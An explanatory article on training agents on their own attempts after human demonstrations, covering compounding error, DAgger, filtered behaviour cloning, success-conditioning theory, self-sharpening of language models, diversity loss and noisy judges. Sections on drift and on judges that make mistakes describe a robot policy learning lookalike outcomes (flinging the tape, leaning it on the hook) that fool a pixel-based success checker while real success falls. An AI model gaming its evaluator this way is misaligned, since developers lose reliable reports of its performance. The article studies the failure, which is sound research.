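# Training agents on their own trajectories after human demonstrations: when it helps and when behaviour drifts

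## From copying people to learning from one's own attempts

Robot arms, game-playing programs and language models that operate a computer are all agents, meaning that they choose a series of actions, each of which affects the situation they face next. Many are first trained by imitation. People do the task, a computer records them, and a neural network learns to reproduce what they did. Developers can then add a second stage, in which the agent attempts the task itself and trains further on recordings of those attempts. They do this mostly because human time is expensive, while a robot or simulator can run overnight. But the agent is then learning from its own habits, including bad ones. The second stage is therefore worthwhile only if it compares well with collecting more human examples and doesn't damage what the agent learned in the first.

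### Copying a person

*So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues, 2024) studies robots that gather their own training data. In one task, a robot arm must hang a roll of masking tape on a hook. The roll starts at a random place on the table, and the hook never moves.

A person steers the arm by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements at every step. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including its observations, actions and outcome. A human demonstration is a trajectory that a person produced as an example to copy. The smallest dataset for the tape task held 20 demonstrations. The arm's policy, here a neural network, is the rule that chooses its next movement from the camera images. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to predict the action that the person took from the images at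 each step. Nobody has to define success, and the robot does not have to find it by trial and error.

### Why small errors grow

Supervised learning normally assumes that a model will receive the same kind of examples in use as in training. A policy breaks that assumption as soon as it acts, because each action helps to determine the next observation. Suppose the gripper closes slightly off-centre and the roll hangs at a tilt. If no demonstrator ever held the roll that way, the data contain no example of what to do next, so the next movement is closer to a guess. A bad guess tilts the roll further and leaves the arm in a still less familiar position, a process called compounding error.

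Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case. Let the task last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J stand for the expected total cost. If the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε, measured in the situations that the expert visits, then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

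The bound grows with the square of T because the learner has T opportunities for a first slip, each with a probability of about ε, and after a slip it may incur the full loss at every remaining step, of which there can be nearly T. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows 10 units of extra loss on a 100-step task and 40 on a 200-step task. By comparison, a hundred unconnected predictions at the same error rate would produce a tenth of a mistake on average. The bound is tight in the sense that theorists have constructed problems in which the extra loss grows this fast.

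More demonstrations of the same kind don't always help. Ross and colleagues tested a kart-racing game in which the human expert's laps were nearly all alike, so extra laps showed almost nothing about how to get back to the middle of the track. They also tested Super Mario Bros., where the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so a learner stuck against one had no example of how to get free. Both datasets had poor coverage, which is the range of situations and actions that the training trajectories contain.

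*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows, however, that the choice of training loss can keep the learner's shortfall in reward relative to the expert from growing with the square of the task length, T. The paper uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. With this loss, the shortfall grows only in proportion to T if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's network can represent the expert, and one set of parameters serves every time step. If the total reward also has a fixed ceiling, the bound on the shortfall does not depend on T.

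Robot arms are a harder case. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that such results need a learner that usually matches the expert's action exactly, which is feasible when choosing among words or keys but not when setting a joint angle. They prove that with continuous actions, the error of a simple, smooth policy can grow exponentially with task length, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, describe two remedies. If the system is stable without feedback, the policy can carry out a short sequence of movements before taking a new observation. If it is not, the experimenter can add random noise to the expert's movements during the demonstrations,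 so that the data include small deviations and the recoveries from them. Neither remedy requires going back to the expert after the demonstrations. Compounding error is therefore a reason to worry about what the demonstrations cover, but it does not prove that copying must fail.

Copying has another limit, which better coverage does not remove. Imitation can at best match the demonstrations, as Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) note in π*0.6, a report from the company Physical Intelligence on a robot model that improves through practice. If the people steering the arm were slow and hesitant, a perfect copy is too.

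### DAgger, and what it asks of people

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, as a remedy for compounding error. In the tape example, DAgger would start by training a policy on the demonstrations, letting it move the arm, and recording every situation it gets into, including tilted rolls. An expert would then label each situation with the action he or she would have taken. DAgger would add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain the policy on the whole collection, and run it again. After several rounds, it would keep the version that does best in validation. The expert may also control some of the steps in early rounds, so that a clumsy first policy does not fill the data with situations that a better one would never meet.

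DAgger's guarantee replaces T² with uT:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant.

Here ε measures error in the situations that the successive learners reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can straighten a tilted roll in a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If the roll has fallen off the table and out of reach, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of T. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the guarantee also assumes some policy can achieve a low error in the visited situations.

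In practice, human experts label badly under this scheme, for reasons Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger*. A driver who turns a steering wheel that is not connected to the car gets no feedback, and people rely on feedback to steer well. If control passes back and forth at random between driver and policy, the driver perceives a lag and begins to overcorrect. The scheme also lets a half-trained policy drive the car. In their variant, a person watches, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, and hands control back afterwards; only the actions during the takeover enter the training data. The labels are better, but someone must still watch continuously and react in time, a drawback that *TimelyDAgger* (2026) also notes. Other variants let the robot request help when an ensemble of policies disagrees or when its estimated chance of finishing is low, and they depend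 on the accuracy of those estimates. Amin and colleagues, who do use human takeovers, add that interventions disrupt the task, vary in quality, and do little for subtler aspects of behaviour such as speed.

In DAgger, the learner's behaviour determines which situations appear in the data, and a person supplies the correct action for each. When an agent trains on its own trajectories, it supplies both the situations and the actions, and a judge only rates how well each attempt went. This takes far less human effort but provides much less information, because the judge gives one verdict per attempt, while an expert would give a correct action for every step. If the policy never straightens a tilted roll, the judge can't add that action to the data.

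### The loop

Mirchandani and colleagues give the procedure in a general form that fits most of the work in this field. For the tape it looks like this:

1. People collect a set of demonstrations.
2. Behaviour cloning on these produces a first policy.
3. The policy attempts the task many times. Between attempts a script resets the scene: if the roll is on the hook, the arm replays a recorded motion that pulls it off; if not, the script finds the roll by its colour. Either way the arm then sets it down at a new random spot.
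4. A judge assesses each attempt. For the tape this is a short program, which checks the colour of certain pixels at the hook and whether the gripper has been open for five steps.
5. The accepted attempts join the original demonstrations in a training mixture.
6. A new policy trains on the mixture, and the process returns to step 3.

One pass through steps 3 to 6 is a round. In the simplest version, called filtered behaviour cloning, there is a single round, the judge discards failures, and the learning rule is behaviour cloning throughout.

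Training an agent on its own attempts still requires human work. Mirchandani and colleagues divide this work into supervision, the hours operators spend on demonstrations, and environment design, which covers reset scripts, success detectors and safeguards. A fair estimate of the human effort saved has to count both.

### What the designs vary

The tape task is easy to judge because a roll is either on the hook or not. Folded laundry and open-ended instructions in a video game are harder to judge, so developers use people or trained models. Amin and colleagues label each episode as a success or failure. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's agent for three-dimensional video games, which acts through keyboard and mouse. Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, watches the video of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100 under a written rubric, with 50 or more counting as success. The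 developers calibrated the rubric against human preferences on a small set of trajectories. If a judge mistakes a failure for a success, the failure enters training as an example to imitate.

A person or a model must also choose what the agent practises. The tape robot practises one task from varied starting positions. SIMA 2 practises either on a fixed list of instructions written by people or on instructions proposed by a second Gemini model, which can steer practice toward weak skills. A broader range of tasks widens the training data's coverage but also moves the data further from anything a person has demonstrated.

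The learning rule determines how the agent uses its failures. Filtered behaviour cloning discards them. Reinforcement learning makes actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed them, so a failure can teach the policy what to avoid. Advantage conditioning also uses failures, but through supervised training. In the version of Amin and colleagues, each step subtracts one point from the score, and a failed episode incurs a large penalty at the end. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict the remaining score from the current camera images. The advantage of an action is the reward collected over the next few steps, plus the predicted score at the end of them, minus the score predicted before the action. Suppose the value function predicts 100 more steps, and 20 steps later it predicts 70. The robot has made 30 steps' worth of progress in 20 steps, so the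 advantage is +10. Actions above a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive" and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on all of them, and at run time the operator supplies the positive label. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a case study in robotic chess, applies filtered behaviour cloning and advantage conditioning to the same attempts, so only the labelled variants train on the failures.

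Designs also differ in how much human data they keep in the training mixture. Mirchandani and colleagues usually draw half of each training batch from demonstrations, and in later rounds they replace the old self-generated data with the newest. Amin and colleagues keep all demonstrations and attempts. SIMA 2 practised in the game ASKA without human demonstrations from that game.

The remaining choice is which model each round of training starts from. Amin and colleagues restart from the same pre-trained model every time and retrain on the enlarged dataset. They found this useful for avoiding drift, though they allow that continuing from the latest model might also work. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), on humanoid robots in shops, restarts for the same reason. *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) instead updates the previous round's policy. It trains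 on the initial demonstrations and on stretches in which a fixed repair skill took over from the failing policy and a model accepted the repair. Earlier rounds can influence a restarted policy only through the data they produced, whereas a policy updated from the previous round also keeps useful skills and errors from those rounds in its weights.

### Better at what, and worse at what

An agent can improve in several ways, which do not always occur together. The usual measure is the success rate. Amin and colleagues also report throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, which combines success with speed. A robot that succeeds in 60% of one-minute attempts completes 36 tasks an hour, while one that succeeds in 90% of two-minute attempts completes 27. An agent may also acquire a skill that no demonstration contained, or reach the same performance with fewer human hours. Showing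 that practice saves human hours requires comparing the agent with the policy that the same human effort would have produced if spent on demonstrations. A method can easily improve on the policy the agent had before practice and still do worse than that demonstration-trained policy.

Deterioration also takes several forms. The most obvious is a lower success rate on the task. Another is narrowing, in which the agent loses some of its distinct ways of doing a task, whether or not its success rate falls. Suppose some demonstrators gripped the roll of tape by its rim and others through the hole, but after three rounds of training the arm only grips the rim. It may hang the tape more reliably than before but fail when something blocks the rim.

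Drift is movement away from the human-trained policy in ways the task did not require. For example, an arm might start to fling the roll at the hook, which would satisfy a judge that checks only the pixels and whether the gripper is open. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for any change in the learned function as training moves to new data, and defines forgetting as that change measured on the old data.

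Forgetting, in the plainer sense, is the loss of an ability that the agent had before the latest training. For example, the arm could once hang an oven mitt but cannot after a week of training on tape. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this happens under reinforcement learning, when an agent trained on a narrow reward loses behaviours from the demonstrations before practice has had time to recover them. One kind of change can also worsen another. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) distinguishes the loss of earlier behaviour from the fall in action diversity, and both from the poorer data that a less varied agent then collects for its next round of training. The success rate on the tape task would not reveal any of this until the arm got worse at that task. Detecting narrowing requires counting the different grips, detecting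 drift requires comparing the arm's movements with those of the human-trained policy, and detecting forgetting requires testing the arm on the mitt again.

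## Theory: why training on one's own successes can improve a policy

Training an agent on its own behaviour without any selection does not change it on average. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) makes this point for language models trained on exact samples from their own distribution. Any improvement from filtered behaviour cloning must therefore come from the judge's choice of which attempts to keep. For tasks that end in success or failure, Bayes' rule gives the exact effect of that choice.

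### What the filter does to a policy

Suppose the tape robot has two ways of gripping the roll. Grip A succeeds 90% of the time, and the robot uses it in 20% of attempts. Grip B succeeds 40% of the time, and the robot uses it in the other 80%. In 1,000 attempts, the robot will succeed about 180 times with A and 320 times with B, or 500 times in all. After the judge discards the failures, 36% of the remaining recordings show grip A. A policy that copies those recordings faithfully will use A in 36% of its attempts, and its success rate will rise from 50% to 58%.

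Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives the general rule. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the old policy takes action a in situation s. Let Q(s,a) be its chance of eventual success if it takes a and then carries on as usual, and let V(s) be its chance of success from s averaged over its actions. The policy that copies only successes is then

π₊(a|s) = π(a|s) × Q(s,a) / V(s).

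Training on successful trajectories makes actions that do better than average more likely and the others less likely. It doesn't require estimating Q or V, because discarding the failures weights each action by how often it leads to success.

The new policy cannot do worse than the old one. If it makes a single choice by the new rule and then continues with the old policy, its chance of success is

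V(s) + Var(Q) / V(s),

where Var(Q) is the variance of the success chance across the old policy's actions. A variance is never negative. In the example it is 0.04, and 0.04 / 0.5 gives the eight-point gain. On longer tasks the agent applies the new rule at every step, which can only add to the gain, since each later choice is also at least as good as before. Russo proves that the chance of success does not fall from any situation. The proof assumes a correct judge, a new policy that reproduces the action frequencies of the successful attempts exactly, and an old policy with some chance of success, however small, from everywhere.

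If the robot makes fresh attempts with the new policy and trains on the successes again, the success rate reaches 68%, and it keeps climbing towards the 90% of grip A:

| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of grip A | 20% | 36% | 56% | 74% | 86% | 94% |
| Success rate | 50% | 58% | 68% | 77% | 83% | 87% |

The method descends from reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal introduced in 2007 for robot control. It fits a new policy to the old one's attempts, weighting each attempt by its reward. With a reward of one for success and zero for failure, this is filtered behaviour cloning. In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) proved that repeated rounds lead to the best possible policy, as long as the policy stores its probabilities exactly instead of approximating them with a neural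 network. Russo left the same question open for success conditioning. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) showed that, under similar conditions, repeated rounds converge to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took.

### Why the gains can be small

A round helps only to the extent that variation in the old policy's choices affected the outcome. Russo gives a case in which the policy chooses equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The successes contain almost the same mix of actions as the attempts did, so one round raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the way to the best policy's rate. By the formula, the policy would need 110 rounds to choose the better action nine times in ten. Someone with enough data could compare the two success rates and switch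 to the better action at once.

Rare actions also become common slowly. Since no action can succeed more than 100% of the time, an action's probability can grow by a factor of at most 1/V in a round. If the policy already succeeds half the time, an action that it takes once in 1,000 attempts can rise to at most two in 1,000 in one round, even if it never fails.

Russo regards this caution as the method's main virtue. When exact success conditioning fails, it hardly changes the policy, so it does no damage. He also shows that three quantities are equal in every situation: the relative gain from one changed choice, the variance of the success chances divided by their squared average, and the χ² divergence, a standard measure of how far the action probabilities have moved. In the grip example all three are 0.16, so the success rate rises from 50% to 58% (50% × 1.16). A developer could therefore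 estimate the gain before running the robot again, by comparing the old and new policies on the recorded successes. Nobody has yet shown how well this works with large neural networks.

Filtered copying is also closely related to reinforcement learning. Russo shows that the first small training step on the successes points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, but the two diverge when training continues on the same recordings. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that copying successes maximises a lower bound on expected reward. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that this bound loosens as the policy moves away from the one that collected the attempts. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) adds that a policy trained without failures tends to stay near the collecting policy. This limits its progress until it gathers fresh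 attempts, which is why the loop runs in rounds.

### Actions the policy never tries

The formula multiplies old probabilities, so the probability of an action that the policy never takes stays at zero. If a third grip would work every time but the robot never uses it, the success rate still converges to 90%.

Very rare behaviour is nearly as hard to reach. Suppose a better route needs three unusual steps, and the policy takes each of them 5% of the time. The whole route then appears with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or once in 8,000 attempts, so a robot that makes 1,000 attempts has about a 12% chance of recording it at least once. A single recording would be all the filter keeps if every other route failed, but if the familiar routes work half the time, it is one of about 500 successes and has little influence. This limit is somewhat less strict for neural networks, because they generalise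 between similar situations and seldom give an action a probability of exactly zero, but the agent must still happen to take the route before the judge can approve it.

The demonstrations largely determine what the policy will try, and cloning can lose actions that the demonstrators sometimes take. If a person grips the roll through the hole one time in twenty, there is a 36% chance that 20 demonstrations never include that grip, and a policy that matches the recorded frequencies will then never use it. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* that in some tasks, when demonstrations are too few, there is at least a 50% chance that no policy restricted to the clone's actions comes close to the demonstrator's performance. When this happens, no amount of practice by the clone can make up for the missing action, but a few more demonstrations might.

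Their remedy changes the first stage of training so that the policy acts more randomly where demonstrations are sparse and stays close to an ordinary behaviour-cloned policy where they are plentiful. On simulated and real robots, this policy performed no worse than the cloned one before reinforcement learning and improved faster during it.

Language models show the same dependence on coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), as Wagenmaker and colleagues describe it, finds that a measure of coverage predicts how well a model will do when it draws many answers and keeps the best. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tests different sources of training data on problems that a model had failed to solve in repeated attempts. After training on its own selected answers, the model could solve zero to two of these problems in each run, compared with 8 to 11 after training on an external teacher's answers. Both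 methods used plain supervised learning, so the difference came from the source of the answers.

### Collecting data with something stronger than the policy

An agent can get past this limit if something better than the policy alone chooses the actions during practice and the policy then learns to copy them. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced this idea as expert iteration and applied it to the board game Hex. At each position, a search program (the expert) simulates many continuations and chooses a move. A neural network (the apprentice) guides which moves the search examines first and may also estimate how good the resulting positions are. The network then trains to predict the search program's moves. A better network makes the next search more effective, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

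Search typically scores each candidate move by its estimated value plus a bonus for moves it has examined less, so it tries actions that the network alone would seldom choose. If search raised the probability of each of the three unusual steps from 5% to 50%, the rare route would appear in one of eight attempts on average. Expert iteration also resembles DAgger, with a program replacing the human expert. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes expert iteration as a form of policy iteration, the classical procedure of evaluating a policy and then improving it, except that search looks several moves ahead. AlphaZero used the same principle to reach superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, and *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies it to language models. The policy keeps improving only while search finds better moves than the network would choose alone.

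A robot that has dropped a roll of tape cannot return to the moment before and try another movement, as a board-game program can with its moves. Robotics researchers therefore use less demanding methods to improve on the policy's movements, several of which Wagenmaker and colleagues list. A learned value function can pick the best of several proposed movements, or a small additional network can correct the policy's movements. The fixed repair skill in *Skill-Space Shooting* serves the same purpose.

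Guidance is another option. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) combines two cloned policies, one that receives the goal as an input and one that does not, and exaggerates the difference between them. In the grip example, the corresponding ratio between the success-copying policy and the old one is Q/V. Cubing that ratio before applying it would raise the use of grip A from 20% to 74% in a single round, the same as three ordinary rounds. Unlike a separate controller, though, guidance still multiplies old probabilities, so it makes rare good actions more common but cannot supply an absent one.

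### When a model is its own judge

Some language models improve after training on their own answers with no outside judge. This is surprising, because reprocessing a model's output cannot add information that the model lacked. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains the improvement as sharpening, in which training shifts probability towards the answers the model already rates most highly.

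Sharpening can help because a model can assign the correct answer a higher probability than any other answer and still usually answer wrongly, as *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) points out. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 30% and fourteen wrong answers have 5% each, so a random sample is right 30% of the time. Squaring every probability and rescaling them to add up to one raises the correct answer's probability to 72%. This improves accuracy without the model learning anything new about the question.

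For a model that writes one word at a time, finding the most likely complete answer is hard, but computing the probability of a finished answer is easy. Huang and colleagues use this difference. Their simplest method samples many answers to each question, keeps the one to which the original model gives the highest probability, and trains on it. This is filtered behaviour cloning that selects answers by the model's own confidence and includes no human-written answers in the training mixture.

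The number of samples needed depends on a coverage coefficient, which is the average, over questions, of one divided by the probability of the most likely answer. For the question above, it is 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. Huang and colleagues prove that for some families of models, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. Their simple method comes close to that minimum. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for trying unfamiliar answers can do better when the family of models has a simple enough structure, because the probabilities of some answers then provide information about others.

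In their experiments, choosing the most likely of 50 answers beat random sampling for every combination of model and task. Compared with greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most likely next word at every step, each model improved on at least one task, but some results got worse as the number of samples grew. One weak model's confidence was a poor guide to correctness. In another case, choosing the most likely answer favoured short answers, which tend to have higher probability but leave out useful reasoning. The researchers then trained models on the selected answers in four favourable cases, and accuracy rose by 2% to 19% relative to greedy decoding. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each training run. In one case, accuracy dropped at first and took most of the training to recover.

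Tomihari and Sato (2026) show in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* that raising answer probabilities to a power, as in the squaring example, gives exactly the policy that reinforcement learning would reach if the reward were the model's own log-probability and a penalty kept the policy near the original model. How much this improves real performance depends on the covariance between confidence and correctness. If a model tends to be more confident when it is wrong, sharpening makes it worse.

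Later experiments fit this account. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained models of several sizes on logic puzzles without an outside check on their answers. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 7.8% to 8.4%, while a model four times larger improved by 31% relative to its starting accuracy. The paper estimates that models need a starting accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles to benefit usefully. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) used reinforcement learning both to sharpen small models and to train them on a real task reward in mathematics. Sharpening gave limited gains and was prone to instability, while training on the task reward worked considerably better. An outside judge provides information about which answers are correct, which the model's confidence can only approximate.

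Even with an outside judge, much of the benefit may come from making the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) reports that base models catch up with their further-trained versions on agent tasks when given enough attempts.

### Where the guarantee fails

Real training uses a finite set of recordings and a network that fits them imperfectly. Russo bounds the damage from an imperfect fit. If the trained policy's loss exceeds that of the exact success-copying policy by Δ, added up over a whole attempt, their success rates differ by at most

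√(MΔ / 2).

M is one when each action has a predictable result, as in writing text. An excess loss of 0.02 then allows a shortfall of ten points, more than the eight points gained in the grip example. M can be larger when luck affects the result. For example, a roll of tape may bounce onto the hook. The recording counts as a success, but a policy that copies the movements cannot reproduce the bounce. The successful recordings then show some situations more often than the new policy will meet them. The bound does not specify how many recordings a good fit requires, and it does not account for mistaken verdicts or good actions that are missing by chance.

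Keeping human demonstrations in the training data also changes the target, because the network then learns a blend of the success-copying policy and the demonstrators' behaviour. This blend may be safer, but the proof does not cover it.

When a task gives a score, a developer must also decide what score counts as success. Russo simulates 100 actions. Ninety-nine average 0.5, with scores that swing between very low and very high, and one reliably scores about 0.9. A fairly high threshold picks out the reliable action and improves the policy faster than weighting attempts by their scores. If the threshold is too high, the erratic actions pass it more often than the reliable one, and the average score falls.

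The guarantee can also fail when developers relabel failures as successes at a different task. For example, if a robot told to hang the tape on the left hook hangs it on the right one, developers can use the recording as a successful example for the instruction "right hook". Relabelling lets them train on every attempt, but Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) prove in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that it can make a policy worse, and that in some cases the policy keeps getting worse with each round.

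Suppose, for example, that movement L ends at the left hook 60% of the time and at the right hook 40%, and movement R does the reverse. The current policy always chooses the movement that suits the instruction, so it succeeds 60% of the time. After equal practice on both instructions, 60% of the attempts that ended at the left hook used L and 40% used R. A policy that copies them will use R in 40% of its attempts at the left hook, and its success rate will fall to 52%. This happens because relabelling pools attempts made for different goals, so more data or a larger network would not help, and the filter recovers only part of what the pooling lost.

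The harm arises when different goals call for different actions in the same situations. On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues found that correcting for the pooling brought a median gain of only 3%. The median gain rose to 149% when they skewed the distribution of actions and 62% when they skewed the distribution of goals. The guarantee also returns if the agent practises only one goal, because the method then becomes a form of reward-weighted regression again. Unpredictable environments are a further complication. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and Faccio, 2025) shows that the policies these methods learn change only gradually as a fully predictable environment becomes slightly random.

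Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, identify a narrower limitation, which is that relabelling does not combine parts of different recordings. Suppose some recordings show a robot moving tape from the table to a tray, and others show it moving tape from the tray to the hook. Together they contain a route from table to hook, but no single recording does. Relabelling pairs a situation only with goals the robot reached later in the same attempt, so the policy never trains on the goal "hook" while the tape is on the table. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) gives a small example in which such a policy chooses the wrong action at the first step. Reinforcement-learning methods that learn a value function can combine the two kinds of recording, because the value of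 reaching the tray carries over from one to the other.

Ghugare and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes by asking for journeys between regions that no single recording connected. Two common relabelling methods did poorly, and giving one of them ten times as much data or a deeper network did not help much. The researchers also tried finding another recording that passed near the original goal and taking a new goal from later in that recording. This improved one of the methods on five of six maze tasks, but it requires measuring how close situations are to each other, which can be hard with camera images.

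## Theory: why repeated self-training can narrow or degrade a policy

Russo's guarantee for training on successful trajectories covers only the success rate, so a policy can satisfy it while losing alternative ways of doing the task. In practice, chance, errors in judging success and imperfect copying also break its assumptions. Each round starts from the policy the last one produced, so effects that may be too small to notice in one round can build up.

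### Losing a grip by chance

Suppose the tape robot can hold the roll by its rim or through the hole, and the demonstrators used each grip half the time. In every round the robot makes 50 attempts, a new policy copies them, and the developer deletes the older recordings. If 28 of the first 50 attempts use the rim, the next policy will use the rim 56% of the time, and the share in the following round will vary around 56%. Because both grips always work, the judge's selection does not push the share back toward half. Once all 50 attempts in a round use the same grip, later policies will never use the other.

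A convenient measure of diversity is the chance that two random attempts use different grips, which starts at 50%. Two attempts by a new policy amount to copies of two recordings picked at random from the n it trained on. With probability 1/n they copy the same recording and must match. Otherwise they differ as often as two attempts by the old policy would. Each round therefore multiplies the expected diversity by

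1 − 1/n.

With 50 recordings, diversity falls by 2% a round and halves in about 34 rounds. With 500 recordings, it takes about 346 rounds to halve. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) points out that geneticists use the same calculation, called the Wright–Fisher model, to describe how one variant of a gene takes over a finite population by chance alone.

An average over many training runs would hide this loss. Each robot is equally likely to settle on either grip, so across a hundred separately trained robots the rim's share would stay near 50% even after almost every robot had settled on one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for studying individual runs, because developers of large models can usually afford only one.

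Rare behaviour disappears first. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) analysed models that match the frequencies in their data exactly, with no judge and no original data kept. The time before an item is lost grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original data. By their bound, a grip that appears in 10 of the original recordings has at least an 82% chance of surviving ten rounds, and one that appears in two has at least a 29% chance. They conclude that forgetting is slow when datasets are large. That is reassuring for common words in a text corpus, but less so for a robot with a few dozen recordings, where the rare ones may be the only examples of recovering from an awkward position.

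Keeping human demonstrations in the training data counteracts the loss. Suppose they carry 10% of the weight in every round. If the rim's share has fallen to 20%, the next policy will use the rim 23% of the time on average (10% of 50% plus 90% of 20%). If demonstrations carry half the weight, it will use the rim 35% of the time on average. With a 10% weight and 50 new attempts per round, diversity settles at about 92% of its starting value instead of falling towards zero.

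Some learning rules narrow a policy even without sampling noise. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) mathematically modelled GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their model, which includes no human demonstrations, the correct type of answer that was most common at the start eventually crowds out the other correct types. By contrast, exact copying of successes would keep equally successful types in their original proportions, apart from chance.

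### Judges that make mistakes

Suppose a robot succeeds in 30% of its attempts, and its judge accepts 90% of the successes and 15% of the failures. In 1,000 attempts, the judge accepts 270 successes and 105 failures, so 72% of the accepted attempts are successes. A policy that copies the accepted attempts will succeed 72% of the time. If the judge's error rates stay the same, each round multiplies the odds of success by six (0.90 / 0.15), so the next round will bring the success rate to 94%. A judge that makes many errors can therefore still be useful, as long as it accepts a larger share of successes than of failures.

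Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how bad a judge can be in a simpler setting. A model labels an unlimited number of examples, a judge discards some, and a two-way classifier trains on the rest by ordinary supervised learning, with no human labels. Let φ be the judge's acceptance rate for correct labels and ψ its rate for wrong ones. The classifier becomes perfectly accurate if the labelling model's error rate is below

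1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and perfectly wrong if it is above. For the robot's judge this threshold is 86%, comfortably above an error rate of 70%. The jump comes from the fact that a classifier with endless data learns whichever label is in the majority. A policy that imitates its recordings also reproduces the minority, so it reaches 72% and needs more rounds to go further.

Feng and colleagues also trained a network to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, where answers can be checked exactly. At least one of the network's top 50 candidate answers was within 1% of the correct answer for 60% of the matrices, but its top-ranked answer was that close for only 19%. A new network trained on 10 million unchecked answers from the first network did worse than the first, despite having 50 times as much training data. Accuracy nearly doubled when a perfect judge selected the answers. In a second experiment,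 on news summaries, Llama-3 wrote better summaries than the older Llama-2 but was little better than random selection at choosing which of Llama-2's summaries to train on.

All of this assumes that the judge's errors have no pattern. Suppose instead that the arm sometimes leaves the roll leaning against the hook, where it covers the right pixels without hanging. The judge accepts 95% of these lookalikes but only 90% of real successes, because the gripper occasionally blocks the camera's view. Each round multiplies the ratio of lookalikes to successes by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. If there is one lookalike for every nine successes at the start, lookalikes are as common as successes after about 41 rounds and nine times as common after about 81. Over the first 41 rounds, the true success rate falls from 90% to 50%, but the share of attempts that the judge accepts rises from 90.5% to 92.5%,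 so a developer who looked only at the judge's verdicts would think the robot was still improving.

Researchers disagree about whether a single number can predict such outcomes. Rad and colleagues use Youden's J, the judge's acceptance rate for successes minus its acceptance rate for failures. In their model, the policy learns when J is positive, drifts aimlessly when J is zero and collapses when J is negative. As long as J stays positive, noise affects only the speed of learning. When they added random errors to the verdicts on a language model's Python programs, learning turned into decline as J crossed zero. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) disputes that J is enough. In its controlled reinforcement-learning experiments, systematic errors delayed learning, stopped it early or destroyed it, and neither J nor the overall error rate predicted which would happen.

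The tape example suggests how both findings can hold. If one failure in a hundred is a lookalike at the start, the judge accepts about 16% of all failures and J is 0.74. Training removes the ordinary failures first, until only lookalikes are left. The judge accepts 95% of those, so J falls to −0.05. J indicates the direction of learning at each moment, but its starting value doesn't determine where training ends. Rad and colleagues note that the error rates can change as the policy does.

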